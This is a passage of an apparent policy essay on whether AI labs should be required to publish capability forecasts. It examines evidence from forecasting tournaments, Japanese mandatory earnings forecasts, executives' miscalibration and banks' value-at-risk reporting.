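Lab leaders have often made public predictions before anyone asks them for a formal forecast, as Amodei did by predicting AGI by 2026. A chief executive who has named a date has a reason to defend it, and requiring a formal forecast later doesn't undo the earlier statement.

A publication requirement can cover narrow questions on which forecasters haven't already taken a public position. Someone who has predicted AGI by 2026, for example, hasn't committed to when a model will solve 20 of 40 hacking challenges, and can give a fresh answer without appearing to retreat. Narrow questions are also easier to score.

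A rule could also have staff who haven't spoken in public write the first draft. They would still know what their chief executive thinks, so they would be writing for an audience with known views. To reduce the pressure to conform, the lab could collect staff estimates before leaders see them and keep the originals. A regulator could then ask why if the official forecast differs from most of them.

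A lab's plans are also commitments, and they can bias its forecasts. Suppose a lab has approved a training run for March and security improvements for the following year. If it drafts its forecast in February, an honest estimate of when a capability will arrive might imply that the security work will come too late. Its forecasters would be criticising a decision their bosses had already made, and would be tempted to find reasons to predict a later date. A forecast written before the lab approved the run could still influence the plan.

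The EU Code doesn't guarantee this order, because it schedules the regular reassessment of a lab's framework based on when a model was released, not when the lab will make its next big decision. A rule could require a forecast before each major training run. Companies order chips and build data centres years ahead, so the forecast would come after some commitments, but the lab could still change its security plans and the date of the run.

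The layout of the form may also matter. METR's template puts the probability and the percentiles above the justification, assumptions and uncertainties. Anyone who fills it in from top to bottom will commit to an answer before explaining it, as the people who bolstered their views did. It would take almost no effort to put the reasons for and against an early arrival at the top, and have the lab date and save them before anyone enters a number.

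From the second year onward, the lab also has last year's forecast to defend. A lab is therefore probably most self-critical the first time it answers a question, and a requirement that works well at first could work less well with repetition. One remedy is to have someone new write an estimate before seeing the old one. The lab would then compare the two and explain the difference, which would keep a record of how its view had changed.

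### Who has to do the explaining

In the experiments, the person who formed the judgment also expected to defend it, whereas under the EU Code the company submits a written justification. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* notes that an organisation's accountability through something like an annual report is quite different from an individual's accountability for a particular case. Researchers who supply a few figures to a compliance team may never expect anyone to ask them about those figures.

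Accountability affects a person's thinking only if they feel it. Hall and colleagues describe this feeling as the expectation that an audience they care about may evaluate their decision, with rewards or penalties depending on the result. A lab can be under a strict legal duty even if nobody involved in its forecast feels accountable.

A rule could change this quite easily by making the lab name the two or three people most responsible for each estimate and have them spend an hour answering questions from outside experts. The experts would need to recognise a weak argument, so evaluators embedded in the lab would suit the job better than officials who have seen only the filing. They should ask how the forecasters reached their date and what evidence would change it. If the experts argue for a date of their own, the forecasters will learn which answer makes the interview go smoothly.

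It is harder to ensure that labs see the demand for forecasts as legitimate. A company that signed the EU Code voluntarily has at least accepted that the AI Office may ask for them. A law that applied to every lab would also cover companies that had refused to sign and regard the questions as interference. These companies may have the most to learn from forecasting, but they are also the most likely to respond by defending the views they already hold or giving the job to someone with no influence.

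## Whether being scored against outcomes improves forecasts

Evaluators can hold forecasters accountable for how they reached a conclusion ("process accountability") or for whether it proved correct ("outcome accountability"). An expert who interviews a lab's forecasters can judge their reasoning immediately, but has to wait to find out whether the forecast was right. The EU Code relies on process accountability, because it requires labs to justify their estimates but doesn't require anyone to score those estimates against outcomes.

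Most of the older experiments favor holding people accountable for their methods rather than their results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews studies in which people who had to explain their methods gave better-calibrated probabilities than people who answered only for results. Those who explained their methods also searched for information more thoroughly and found it easier to abandon failing investments. The usual explanation is that people can control how they think but not how events turn out, so telling them only to be right makes them anxious without showing them how to improve.

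Patil and colleagues doubt that these findings apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, nobody told participants which methods the evaluators approved of, so the safest approach was to think through every likely objection. Organisations usually have approved methods, which employees can follow without thinking hard. The experiments also tended to give people an interview about their methods but only a score or a bonus for their results, so some of the benefit may have come from feeling respected.

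Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so participants also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, and such learning is the main reason to score forecasts.

### A ten-month experiment

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues gave people more time to learn, in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 volunteers forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. They could answer up to 137 questions and revise their probabilities until each question closed. Some worked alone and others in teams of 13.

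Everyone took the same 90-minute course on forecasting, which taught techniques such as checking how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three groups:

- The outcome group received a Brier score whenever one of their questions closed, and could see how they ranked.
- The process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it measured habits that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as revising forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning.
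- The hybrid group received both kinds of score, with equal weight.

The process group also learned how each question turned out, so its members could check their own forecasts, but they didn't receive accuracy scores until the season ended. The experiment therefore tests whether judging people on outcomes adds anything to showing them the outcomes.

A separate set of volunteers forecast the same events with no accountability, training or feedback. The table gives the Brier score of each group's average forecast. The tournament's scale runs from 0 to 2, so a yes-or-no forecast scores twice what it would on the scale used earlier. Always saying 50% would score 0.5.

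| Group | Brier score of the average forecast |
| --- | --- |
| No accountability | 0.411 |
| Process | 0.330 |
| Hybrid | 0.297 |
| Outcome | 0.277 |

The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the season. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the researchers' estimates imply that the outcome group's scores were better by about 0.04 by the end. The outcome group's average forecast also increased its lead while each question was open. Chang and colleagues suggest that people judged on outcomes felt free to try different approaches and keep the ones that worked, while the process group stuck to approved methods.

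In all three groups, people who reported using more techniques from the course made more accurate forecasts, so the approved methods don't seem to have been the problem. The process group had the strongest incentive to use them, but it was still less accurate than the outcome group in a regression that controlled for how much people used them.

This result weakens the older case for process accountability but does not overturn it. Averaged over the whole season, the difference between individuals in the two groups was only about 5%, and on another measure of accuracy the difference could have been due to chance. More people also dropped out of the process group (22% of those working alone, compared with 14% in the outcome group). For the first three months, the process group received examples of good reasoning instead of ratings of their own reasoning. Faster and more detailed feedback might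 have helped them, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested only one version of each system.

The large gap between the outcome group and the people with no accountability is weaker evidence. The people with no accountability joined after media coverage of earlier tournaments and faced fewer entry requirements, and the researchers say the groups were not well matched. A lack of training probably doesn't explain the gap, because an untrained group that was accountable for outcomes scored 0.269. But the people with no accountability may have been less able or less interested to begin with.

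Process accountability did make people better at explaining their reasoning. Forecasters from outside the experiment read the groups' written comments and could then revise their own forecasts. They did so 10.6% of the time after reading the process group's comments, 9.9% after the hybrid group's and 8.2% after the outcome group's. About 85% of these revisions improved accuracy, and the average improvement was similar whichever group had written the comment. Readers also rated the process group's comments as more useful, but mainly because they were longer and mentioned more techniques from the course.

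Individuals in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group and almost as persuasive as those in the process group. This matters for a regulator that wants both accurate dates from a lab and reasoning that other people can use. Adding scores to the EU Code's written justifications would create something close to the hybrid system.

### How much people learn from their scores

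Being scored for longer doesn't necessarily make people better forecasters. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared returning forecasters with newcomers in the same tournament. In the second year, returning forecasters without training averaged a Brier score of 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year they did slightly worse than the newcomers (0.36 and 0.33), although that year's newcomers included people who had already forecast for rival research teams. Previous experience did not significantly improve scores, but training that took less than an hour improved them by between 6% and 12% in each of the four years.

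The Good Judgment Project, the research team behind these experiments, also tested whether people forecast better in teams. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and to receive either no training or about 45 minutes of training in probability. Everyone received Brier scores, so the differences between groups show what training and teamwork added to scoring. The table shows first-year results for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

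| Condition | Score in a question's first week | Score in its last week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Alone, trained | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Team, untrained | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Team, trained | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Untrained teams began slightly ahead of untrained individuals and finished far ahead, perhaps because team members shared news and argued about it as it arrived. The people in a lab who know about training runs, security and testing might benefit in the same way from forecasting together, whether or not anyone outside the lab scores their forecasts.

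*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* disputes these results with a reanalysis in which the effects of training and teamwork shrink, disappear or reverse after adjustment for other variables. Participants chose which questions to answer and when, so some adjustment is reasonable. But adjusting for something that teamwork changes, such as how often people revise their forecasts, would hide part of its effect. Mellers and colleagues had already adjusted for the timing and number of forecasts and still found benefits.

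Scores can also help an organisation choose its forecasters. After the first year, the researchers put the best 2% into elite teams of "superforecasters". In the second year, these teams scored 0.07 in a question's last week, compared with 0.16 for ordinary teams. If their members had only been lucky, they would probably have fallen back towards the average. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) also describes forecasting skill as a stable trait. A lab could therefore benefit from scoring its staff, even if none of them improved, by giving more weight to those with good records.

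### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Some professionals have forecast well without regular scoring. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. One analyst gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The numerical probabilities appeared only in internal versions of the analysts' reports.

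About 94% of the forecasts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. Their average Brier score was 0.074 on the usual scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. Someone who always gave the overall rate at which the events happened as the probability would have scored 0.240.

The forecasts were also well calibrated, though the analysts were somewhat underconfident. Mandel and Barnes's correction would raise a 60% forecast to 75% and a 75% forecast to 90%. The analysts were most underconfident about harder questions and about those that mattered more to policymakers.

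Mandel and Barnes think accountability may explain this caution. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials, and they knew that a mistake on an important subject would have serious consequences. This fits the experiments in which people became less overconfident when they expected to justify themselves. But the study had no comparison group of analysts who didn't have to defend their forecasts. A Policy Options article about the study gives a simpler explanation, that it is hard to be overconfident when you are usually right.

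*Judging political judgment*, a reply by Tetlock and Mellers (2014), points out that 96% of the forecasts were for less than a year ahead and that over half received a nearly perfect score. Experts rated the questions' difficulty afterwards, which left them open to hindsight bias. Tetlock and Mellers also found that their own best teams achieved similar scores over similar periods. A later study of 3,622 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good calibration and underconfidence, and its results did not support the idea that easy topics explained the analysts' skill. That makes the analysts' accuracy more impressive, but it doesn't show that accountability caused it.

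If accountability does make forecasters cautious, it could make a lab understate a danger it has correctly identified. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that telling analysts to beware of overconfidence may mainly make them underconfident, leaving decision-makers with vaguer assessments. Scoring could reveal this problem. In the Canadian data, correcting the forecasts reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But the correction drew on more than 1,500 forecasts, which a lab making eight a year would need 189 years to collect.

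### Why labs would learn more slowly

A lab doesn't need 1,500 forecasts to learn something, but it needs more than the EU Code will produce soon. Suppose a regulator wants to tell a lab whose predictions come true 70% of the time from one whose predictions come true only half the time. It accepts a 5% chance of mistaking the worse lab for the better one, and wants an 80% chance of recognising the better one. The number of independent forecasts it needs is approximately:

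n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 37

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and 80% chances. The regulator would look for at least 24 correct predictions out of 37. Smaller differences in skill take much longer to detect, as the table shows.

| Independent forecasts per year | Years to tell 70% from 50% | Years to tell 70% from 60% |
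| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (four risks, once a year) | 9.3 | 35.5 |
| 8 (four risks, twice a year) | 4.6 | 17.8 |
| 60 (five short-range questions a month) | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Even these figures are too optimistic for a lab's four main risks, because one unexpectedly strong model could make several forecasts wrong at once. If the results within each round have a correlation of 0.3, four forecasts provide only as much information as 2.1 independent ones. The lab that forecasts twice a year would then need almost nine years instead of 4.6.

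The calculation applies to judging a forecaster's record and is less relevant to finding an error in the reasoning. A lab can learn from a single miss if it recorded its reasons and can see which was wrong.

But a single result can be misleading. In September 2011, forecasters in the tournament were asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, based on how often such events had happened in similar periods, and lowered their estimates as time passed. Then, in December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Anyone who judged the methods by this question alone would have concluded that training and teamwork made forecasts worse.

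Labs would also wait longer for feedback. Questions in the first two years of the tournament stayed open for an average of 102 days, while a lab might need two years to find out whether a forecast was right. By then, the person who made it may have left, and the lab may be training its models differently. Mellers, Stone and colleagues note in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that delayed, misleading or missing feedback restricts learning. Even prompt feedback may not help much if there is little of it. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, feedback on 12 cases did not help junior doctors match their confidence to their accuracy.

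A lab's feedback may be misleading as well as slow if the lab decides for itself whether it crossed a threshold. The tournament's organisers wrote questions with clear answers, but most workplace forecasts are less precise. Experts from outside the analysts' division checked the Canadian forecasts with numbers and found that about 20% had ambiguous outcomes. Mandel and Barnes left these out of their main results. A lab that resolved such cases in its own favour would get a better score but learn less.

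Tournament forecasters also had no stake in the events and no power over them. People who predict their own projects can do very badly. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that researchers running medical trials gave, on average, a 72.2% chance that their trials would close on time, but only 13.4% did. Their Brier score on this question was 0.52, about twice as bad as always saying 50%. A lab could easily make a similar mistake about when a training run will finish.

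The tournament paid forecasters the same amount whatever they predicted, so they lacked a lab's financial reasons to distort their answers. Being scored may therefore improve a lab's private judgment without making its published forecasts honest.

### Using short-range questions

Labs could learn faster by forecasting events that happen on the way to a dangerous capability. Suppose the lab from the earlier example has a model that solves 5 of the 40 hacking challenges. It expects each quarter's best model to solve three more than the last, so it forecasts that a model will reach the threshold of 20 in 15 months. If the lab forecasts only that date, it might not discover that it was wrong until a model reaches the threshold.

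If it also forecasts each quarter's score, it can learn much sooner:

| Quarter | Expected score | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 11 | 13 |
| 3 | 14 | 17 |
| 4 | 17 | 21 |

After six months, the lab can see that its models are solving four more challenges each quarter, not the three it forecast. It can move the date it expects them to cross the threshold from month 15 to month 12 and tell the security team, which still has six months to prepare. The score also shows how far off the forecast was, which the lab couldn't learn from a yes-or-no result on whether a model had crossed the threshold.

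Asking many questions about each model wouldn't help much, because the answers would be related. If their correlation were 0.3, thirty questions about one model would be worth about three independent ones, and four questions would be worth about two. If the lab tested six new models a year and results were unrelated across models, thirty questions on each would let a regulator tell a 70% hit rate from 50% in about two years. The questions should therefore cover different models and different subjects, such as computing power and the time staff need to complete a task.

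*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with organisers tracking the accuracy of each type of forecaster. It cites contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated progress. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. This is some evidence that people who know the field can learn from such questions, though the contests covered only a few benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that forecasters as a group underestimated progress again in the 2023 contest.

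The superforecasters' difficulty also shows that a good record in one subject may not carry over to another. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its project *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The two groups performed equally well overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. A lab deciding whose forecasts of hacking ability to trust should therefore look at how well forecasters have predicted AI rather than elections.

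Writing and checking so many questions needn't take much staff time. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that used AI models to write 1,499 forecasting questions and later determine the answers. An expert who checked 100 results found four errors. Expert forecasters judged about 8% of a sample of questions too flawed to use, so someone would still need to review the questions. A regulator could use such a system for questions about public events, but would need access to the lab's test results to check forecasts about unreleased models.

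Short-range questions would still leave out some of what regulators most need to know. Progress can jump, as when the best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 25% within months of the test's release in November 2024. A lab that had predicted steady gains correctly for a year could still have missed that jump. A forecaster can also score well on many ordinary questions and still make one disastrous mistake. Tetlock and Mellers point out that the public would be unlikely to praise forecasters whose only error was failing to predict World War III.

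Test scores also measure the danger only indirectly. A lab might predict exactly how many hacking challenges its next model will solve and still not know whether the model can break into a defended company network. To learn that, it would also have to forecast the results of more realistic tests, which cost more and which it would probably run less often.

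## What happened when companies had to forecast

Companies that forecast their own results stand to gain from them, which makes these companies a closer comparison for AI labs than the volunteers in forecasting tournaments, who had nothing to gain from the events they predicted. Many listed companies publish forecasts of their own sales or earnings, called management forecasts or guidance. Like a lab, such a company knows things that outsiders don't, partly controls the outcome, and has investors who react to the forecast. It also has an advantage over a lab, because it forecasts the same figures every year and they can soon be checked against its accounts.

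### Japan's compulsory forecasts

American companies can choose whether to forecast, so those that do may be unusually skilled or have good news to share. Japan's stock exchanges require listed companies to forecast sales and profits, which lets researchers see what happens when nearly all companies have to forecast.

Kato, Skinner and Kunimura (2009), in *Management Forecasts in Japan*, found that companies required to forecast their earnings still began the year with forecasts that were too high on average. They then lowered them during the year, so most companies met or beat their latest forecast.

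A company might forecast a profit of ¥100 million in April, cut this to ¥90 million in October and ¥80 million in February, and then report ¥82 million. It would have beaten its last forecast by ¥2 million but missed its first by ¥18 million. A lab could similarly postpone its predicted date for a capability twice before the capability arrives. Its last forecast would look good, even though the security team had planned around the first. A regulator that scores forecasts should therefore use the one in force a fixed time before the outcome, such as 12 months.

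Kato and colleagues also found that companies with a history of optimistic forecasts tended to remain more optimistic, and concluded that concern for reputation wasn't enough to make managers accurate. This weakens the argument that a public record of misses would embarrass a lab into forecasting better, since the bias persisted even though investors had years of such records.

The Japanese rules also cover revisions. A company must announce a new forecast when its expectations change significantly, for example by 10% for sales or 30% for ordinary profits (profits before unusual items and tax). A similar rule for labs might require a new filing whenever the expected date moves by 30%. The lab in the earlier anchoring example, whose belief moved from 24 months to 8, would have had to report the change at once. But the rule would still depend on the lab admitting that its belief had changed.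 *Ownership Structure and Disclosure Quality* (Nagata and Nguyen, 2017) measures disclosure quality by companies' attitude to voluntary revisions, which makes sense when almost every company publishes a first forecast because it has to.

The Japanese Business Federation asked for the forecasting requirement to be abolished, according to *Mandatory management forecasts, forecast revisions, and abnormal accruals* (Yamada, 2016).

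### What companies tell investors and what they tell the government

An optimistic forecast could be a sincere mistake or an attempt to impress investors. Researchers can rarely tell which, because they see only the published forecast. In Japan they can also see a private one, because the finance ministry surveys companies every quarter and asks for the same sales and profit forecasts that companies give investors. The ministry keeps each company's answers confidential, and the law forbids officials from using them to penalise anyone.

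Charoenwong, Kimura and Kwan (2020), in *How and Why Do Managers Use Public Forecasts to Guide the Market?*, matched the public and private forecasts of about 1,800 listed companies a year from 2005 onwards. Both were too optimistic on average, but the public forecasts were lower. The difference for profits was at most a tenth of the range that covers the middle half of forecast errors, while the difference for sales was as large as that range.

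Companies seem to have been sincerely overoptimistic, and then to have lowered their forecasts before publishing them. This made the public forecasts more accurate than the private ones, partly by accident, since lowering an overoptimistic forecast usually brings it closer to the truth.

Managers also seem to have steered their results towards the forecasts they had published. Profits landed just above the public forecast suspiciously often, but did not cluster around the private one. Companies whose public forecasts were lower than their private ones also tended to invest less than they had planned, and showed more signs of adjusting their accounts. A lab could likewise steer its results towards its published forecasts, and so get a better Brier score for them than for its private ones without becoming better at forecasting.

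The comparison depends on the private forecasts being honest. Charoenwong and colleagues point out that a company hoping for lower taxes or government help would give the ministry a low profit forecast, but the private forecasts were higher than the public ones. Companies with higher private profit forecasts also invested more, so they were apparently acting on them. Some companies may still have given the ministry an internal target instead of their best guess, which would make their private forecasts more optimistic than their real beliefs.

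Companies also changed their private forecasts more often than their public ones. About 76% of the private forecasts were distinct numbers within the year, compared with 54% of the public ones. The smaller share for public forecasts looks like the anchoring that sceptics expect from labs, but it could also reflect the reporting rules, since companies had to answer the private survey four times a year and needed to revise their public forecasts only after a significant change.

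### Why the same company may forecast high or low

Charoenwong and colleagues explain the direction of the bias with a simple model. A high forecast raises the share price now, which helps if the company has to sell shares before the year ends. A low forecast is easier to beat, which helps managers whose pay or job depends on beating it. The best amount of bias, from the managers' point of view, is:

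bias = (effect on the share price × chance of needing money) − gain from beating the forecast

A positive bias means the public forecast is higher than the private one. The table uses invented values of 2 for the effect on the share price and 0.5 for the gain from beating the forecast.

| Chance of needing money | Bias | Public forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −0.3 | Too low |
| 25% | 0 | Honest |
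| 50% | +0.5 | Too high |

The data fit this pattern. Companies that named financing as their most pressing concern switched from shading their public forecasts down to shading them up, especially if they relied on selling shares. Companies whose executives received more of their pay as bonuses shaded their forecasts down more. Executives' pay, particularly their bonuses, tended to rise in the year after a low public forecast, while ordinary employees' pay rose much less. Chief executives with at least seven years in the job, who had less to fear from the board, shaded their profit forecasts about 60% less.

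These are mostly correlations, and companies with large bonuses may differ in other ways. The evidence about investors' attention is stronger. When events in other countries and industries distracted a company's foreign investors, the company shaded its forecasts down less. Those events had little to do with the company itself, so the change probably came from weaker pressure from investors.

A lab that regularly needs billions for computing power resembles the company in the bottom row, and the model suggests that it would forecast AI improvements sooner than it expects them. But if its staff earn bonuses for reaching milestones early, it also has a reason to publish a later date than it expects. An outsider who knew only that labs have incentives couldn't predict whether a particular forecast was too early or too late.

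Lower-level managers can also distort a company's forecast. A summary from the American Accounting Association describes a study of Japanese companies in which these managers helped to set their own budgets. They can ask for targets they know they can beat, and executives then build the company's forecast from those targets. Each extra point of participation in budgeting, on a scale from 1 to 7, raised the chance of a pessimistic public forecast by about 3 percentage points. The effect was stronger where the managers' pay depended on performance. At an AI lab, a research team could similarly mislead executives by promising them a cautious date, before any lawyer saw the forecast.

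Companies seem to forecast more carefully when the economy is hard to predict. Kitagawa (2021), in *Macroeconomic uncertainty and management forecast accuracy*, found fewer overoptimistic errors in Japanese companies' forecasts at such times. Share prices also fell further after a missed forecast in these periods, so managers may have lowered their forecasts to avoid a larger fall rather than because they understood the economy better.

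### American companies and beatable targets

American managers can influence expectations without publishing a forecast, by guiding the analysts who advise investors. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $1.10 a share, while its managers expect $1.02. If the managers talk the analysts down to $1.00 and then report $1.02, newspapers will say the company beat expectations, though it earned 8 cents less than analysts first predicted.

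Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, examined this pattern, in which analysts start out optimistic, then lower their estimates to a level the company can beat. They linked it to managers' incentive to report good news before selling shares, either for the company or from their own holdings. This link is less well established than the lowering of estimates itself.

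Teoh, Chang and Zhang (2009) also studied the opposite case, in which managers guide expectations up and then deliberately miss them. This can help a company that plans to buy back its own shares, because it benefits from a lower price.

In both Japan and America, companies' forecasts start high and then fall. But an American company that dislikes its prospects can decline to forecast, while a Japanese company has to publish a forecast and can only choose what to put in it. A mandate for labs would therefore produce more forecasts, including from labs that would rather say nothing, but it wouldn't stop them from managing expectations.

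### Finance chiefs' overconfidence

Much of the error in company forecasts may come from sincere overconfidence. For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, every quarter from 2001 to 2011. They asked the executives to predict the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, and to give a low and a high figure, which correspond to the 10th and 90th percentiles in METR's template. The executives couldn't influence the market and about half didn't give their names, so they had little reason to distort their answers.

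The table shows where the actual returns fell, across more than 13,300 forecasts.

| Actual return | If forecasters were well calibrated | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below the low figure | 10% | 30.5% |
| Between the two figures | 80% | 36.3% |
| Above the high figure | 10% | 33.2% |

The executives' ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, but would have needed to be 42.2 points wide to cover 80% of the yearly returns since 1950. Everyone who answered the same survey was predicting the same return, so the 13,300 forecasts contain far less information than 13,300 independent ones would. The financial crisis also accounts for some of the worst results, but even in the calm years from 2003 to 2006, only 59% of returns fell inside the ranges.

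If a lab's forecast dates were equally overconfident, a capability would arrive before its 10th-percentile date about 30% of the time. A security team that planned to be ready by that date, accepting a 10% risk of being late, would actually face a risk of about 30%.

Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that executives forecast better about their own companies than about the stock market. This matters for labs, which might be expected to do better because they know their own models better than a finance chief knows the market. Executives who gave narrow ranges for the market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' investments. The researchers couldn't see how those investments turned out, but the ranges implied a volatility of about 5%, compared with 36.5% for the return on capital of listed companies in 2001–2007.

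### Whether past misses widened the ranges

Some executives answered the survey for years and could see each time whether their last range had been wide enough. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) found that they widened their range by almost 15% after a miss. Their ranges had been only 12.3 points wide, so this added about 2 points. At 2 points per miss, it would take them about 14 misses to reach the 40.6 points needed to match stock market history.

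In practice they would never have got there, because they learned less from each miss. The first added 3 points and the ninth added nothing. The executives with the worst initial calibration also learned least, widening their ranges by 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for those with the best. When the survey was extended to 2017, only 24% of the newer returns fell inside the ranges.

Boutros and colleagues show that someone who updates beliefs correctly but starts out far too certain would behave in roughly this way, treating each miss as bad luck. The executives could not have seen the problem in their central estimates, because the average forecast return and the average actual return were both 5%. A lab could similarly have a good record on its median forecasts and still be badly wrong about how early a capability might arrive.

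More recently, *The decrease in confidence with forecast extremity* (Sonsino and Roth, 2025) found that finance chiefs who made more extreme forecasts partly corrected for this by giving wider ranges. But the optimistic ones still assumed less than half the volatility implied by stock option prices.

These executives got feedback, but nobody asked them to explain a miss, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The outcome group in the ten-month tournament, which received scores and rankings, improved relative to the process group. So a lab might learn more than the executives did if a regulator showed it how often its ranges had missed and asked why.

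### Banks that were punished for missing

Banks get much faster feedback on their risk forecasts and face a penalty for misses. Regulators require large banks to estimate a "value-at-risk", or VaR, for their trading. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, it expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is called a breach.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) describes how regulators use these estimates. A bank must hold capital, a cushion against losses, equal to its ten-day VaR times a multiplier. The multiplier is 3 if the bank had four or fewer breaches in the past year, and rises to 4 if it had ten or more. Reporting a low VaR therefore saves the bank money now, but may cost it money later if breaches raise the multiplier.

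An honest bank would expect about 2.5 breaches in a year of 250 trading days. If breaches are independent, it would have about an 11% chance of five or more. That would bring extra scrutiny and a higher multiplier, so the bank could reasonably add a small safety margin to its estimates.

In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008) examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks. If the banks' risk forecasts had been accurate, losses would have exceeded them on about 74 of those days, but this happened on only two. They estimated that the banks overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%.

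The capital rules alone can't explain the largest of these overstatements. Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR is $30 million. If it reports that figure, it must hold $90 million in capital with few breaches and $120 million with ten. If it overstates its VaR by 50% and has no breaches, it must hold $135 million. Any bank that overstates its VaR by more than a third must hold more capital than the highest multiplier would require on an accurate figure.

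Wang and Deng (2006), in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks?*, suggest why a bank might do this. Investors and customers may read a breach as a sign of danger, and managers may fear punishment even when the number of breaches is within the rules. A newspaper might likewise report that a lab got one forecast in ten wrong, even if the lab had given each forecast a 90% chance of being right.

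Some of the overstatement may have been accidental. Banks estimate separate risks, such as those from interest rates and share prices, then adjust the total because losses rarely occur in all of them at once. If they adjust too little, they overstate the total risk. The definition of a loss also matters. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that many banks test their forecasts against profits that include fees and commissions, which VaR isn't meant to cover. This steady income offsets trading losses and makes breaches rarer, so a poor model can pass. A lab that chose its own tests could introduce a similar flaw, by mistake or on purpose.

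Even so, better forecasts were available. Wang and Deng, then master's students with no access to the banks' trading positions, reconstructed the banks' daily profits from graphs in annual reports and built five standard forecasting models. The best model would have produced 52 breaches across the six banks, and an accurate one should have produced about 53. This result supports the case for independent forecasters.

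### When banks understated their risk

Banks did not always overstate their risk. Begley and colleagues studied large banks in Canada, Europe and the United States from 2002 to 2013. Accurate forecasts at the 99% level would have produced about 0.63 breaches per bank each quarter. The actual average was close, at 0.54, but it combines three very different periods.

| Period | Average breaches per bank each quarter |
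| --- | --- |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

The surprise of the financial crisis probably doesn't fully explain the middle row, because banks that were short of capital had more breaches than other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had an average of 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. Banks short of capital gain the most from reporting a low risk, because new capital is expensive for them and they may be able to raise it more cheaply before regulators notice the breaches.

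Banks that had narrowly exceeded the penalty's threshold of four breaches also had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks that had narrowly stayed below it. They were already under much of the extra scrutiny, so they had less to lose from another breach. A regulator that punished labs after a fixed number of misses could create the same problem.

Banks could understate their risk without inventing anything, because they had to choose how much weight to give recent market swings. Banks short of capital reported VaRs that responded less to those swings. A lab makes similar choices when it assumes a data centre will open late or a new training method won't work. Each assumption can be defensible even if together they make the forecast too reassuring.

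Banks make about 250 of these forecasts a year and learn the result of each the next day. Regulators had that much data and still allowed such large errors to continue for years, so a regulator would find it much harder to discipline a lab that makes four forecasts a year. The banks' forecasts were also least reliable in a crisis, when officials most needed them.

### Environmental predictions that nobody could check

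Companies' financial forecasts at least contain numbers. Since 1970, American law has required federal agencies to predict the environmental effects of major projects, such as dams and highways, before approving them. As under the EU Code, the agency must write down and explain its prediction, but usually nobody scores it afterwards.

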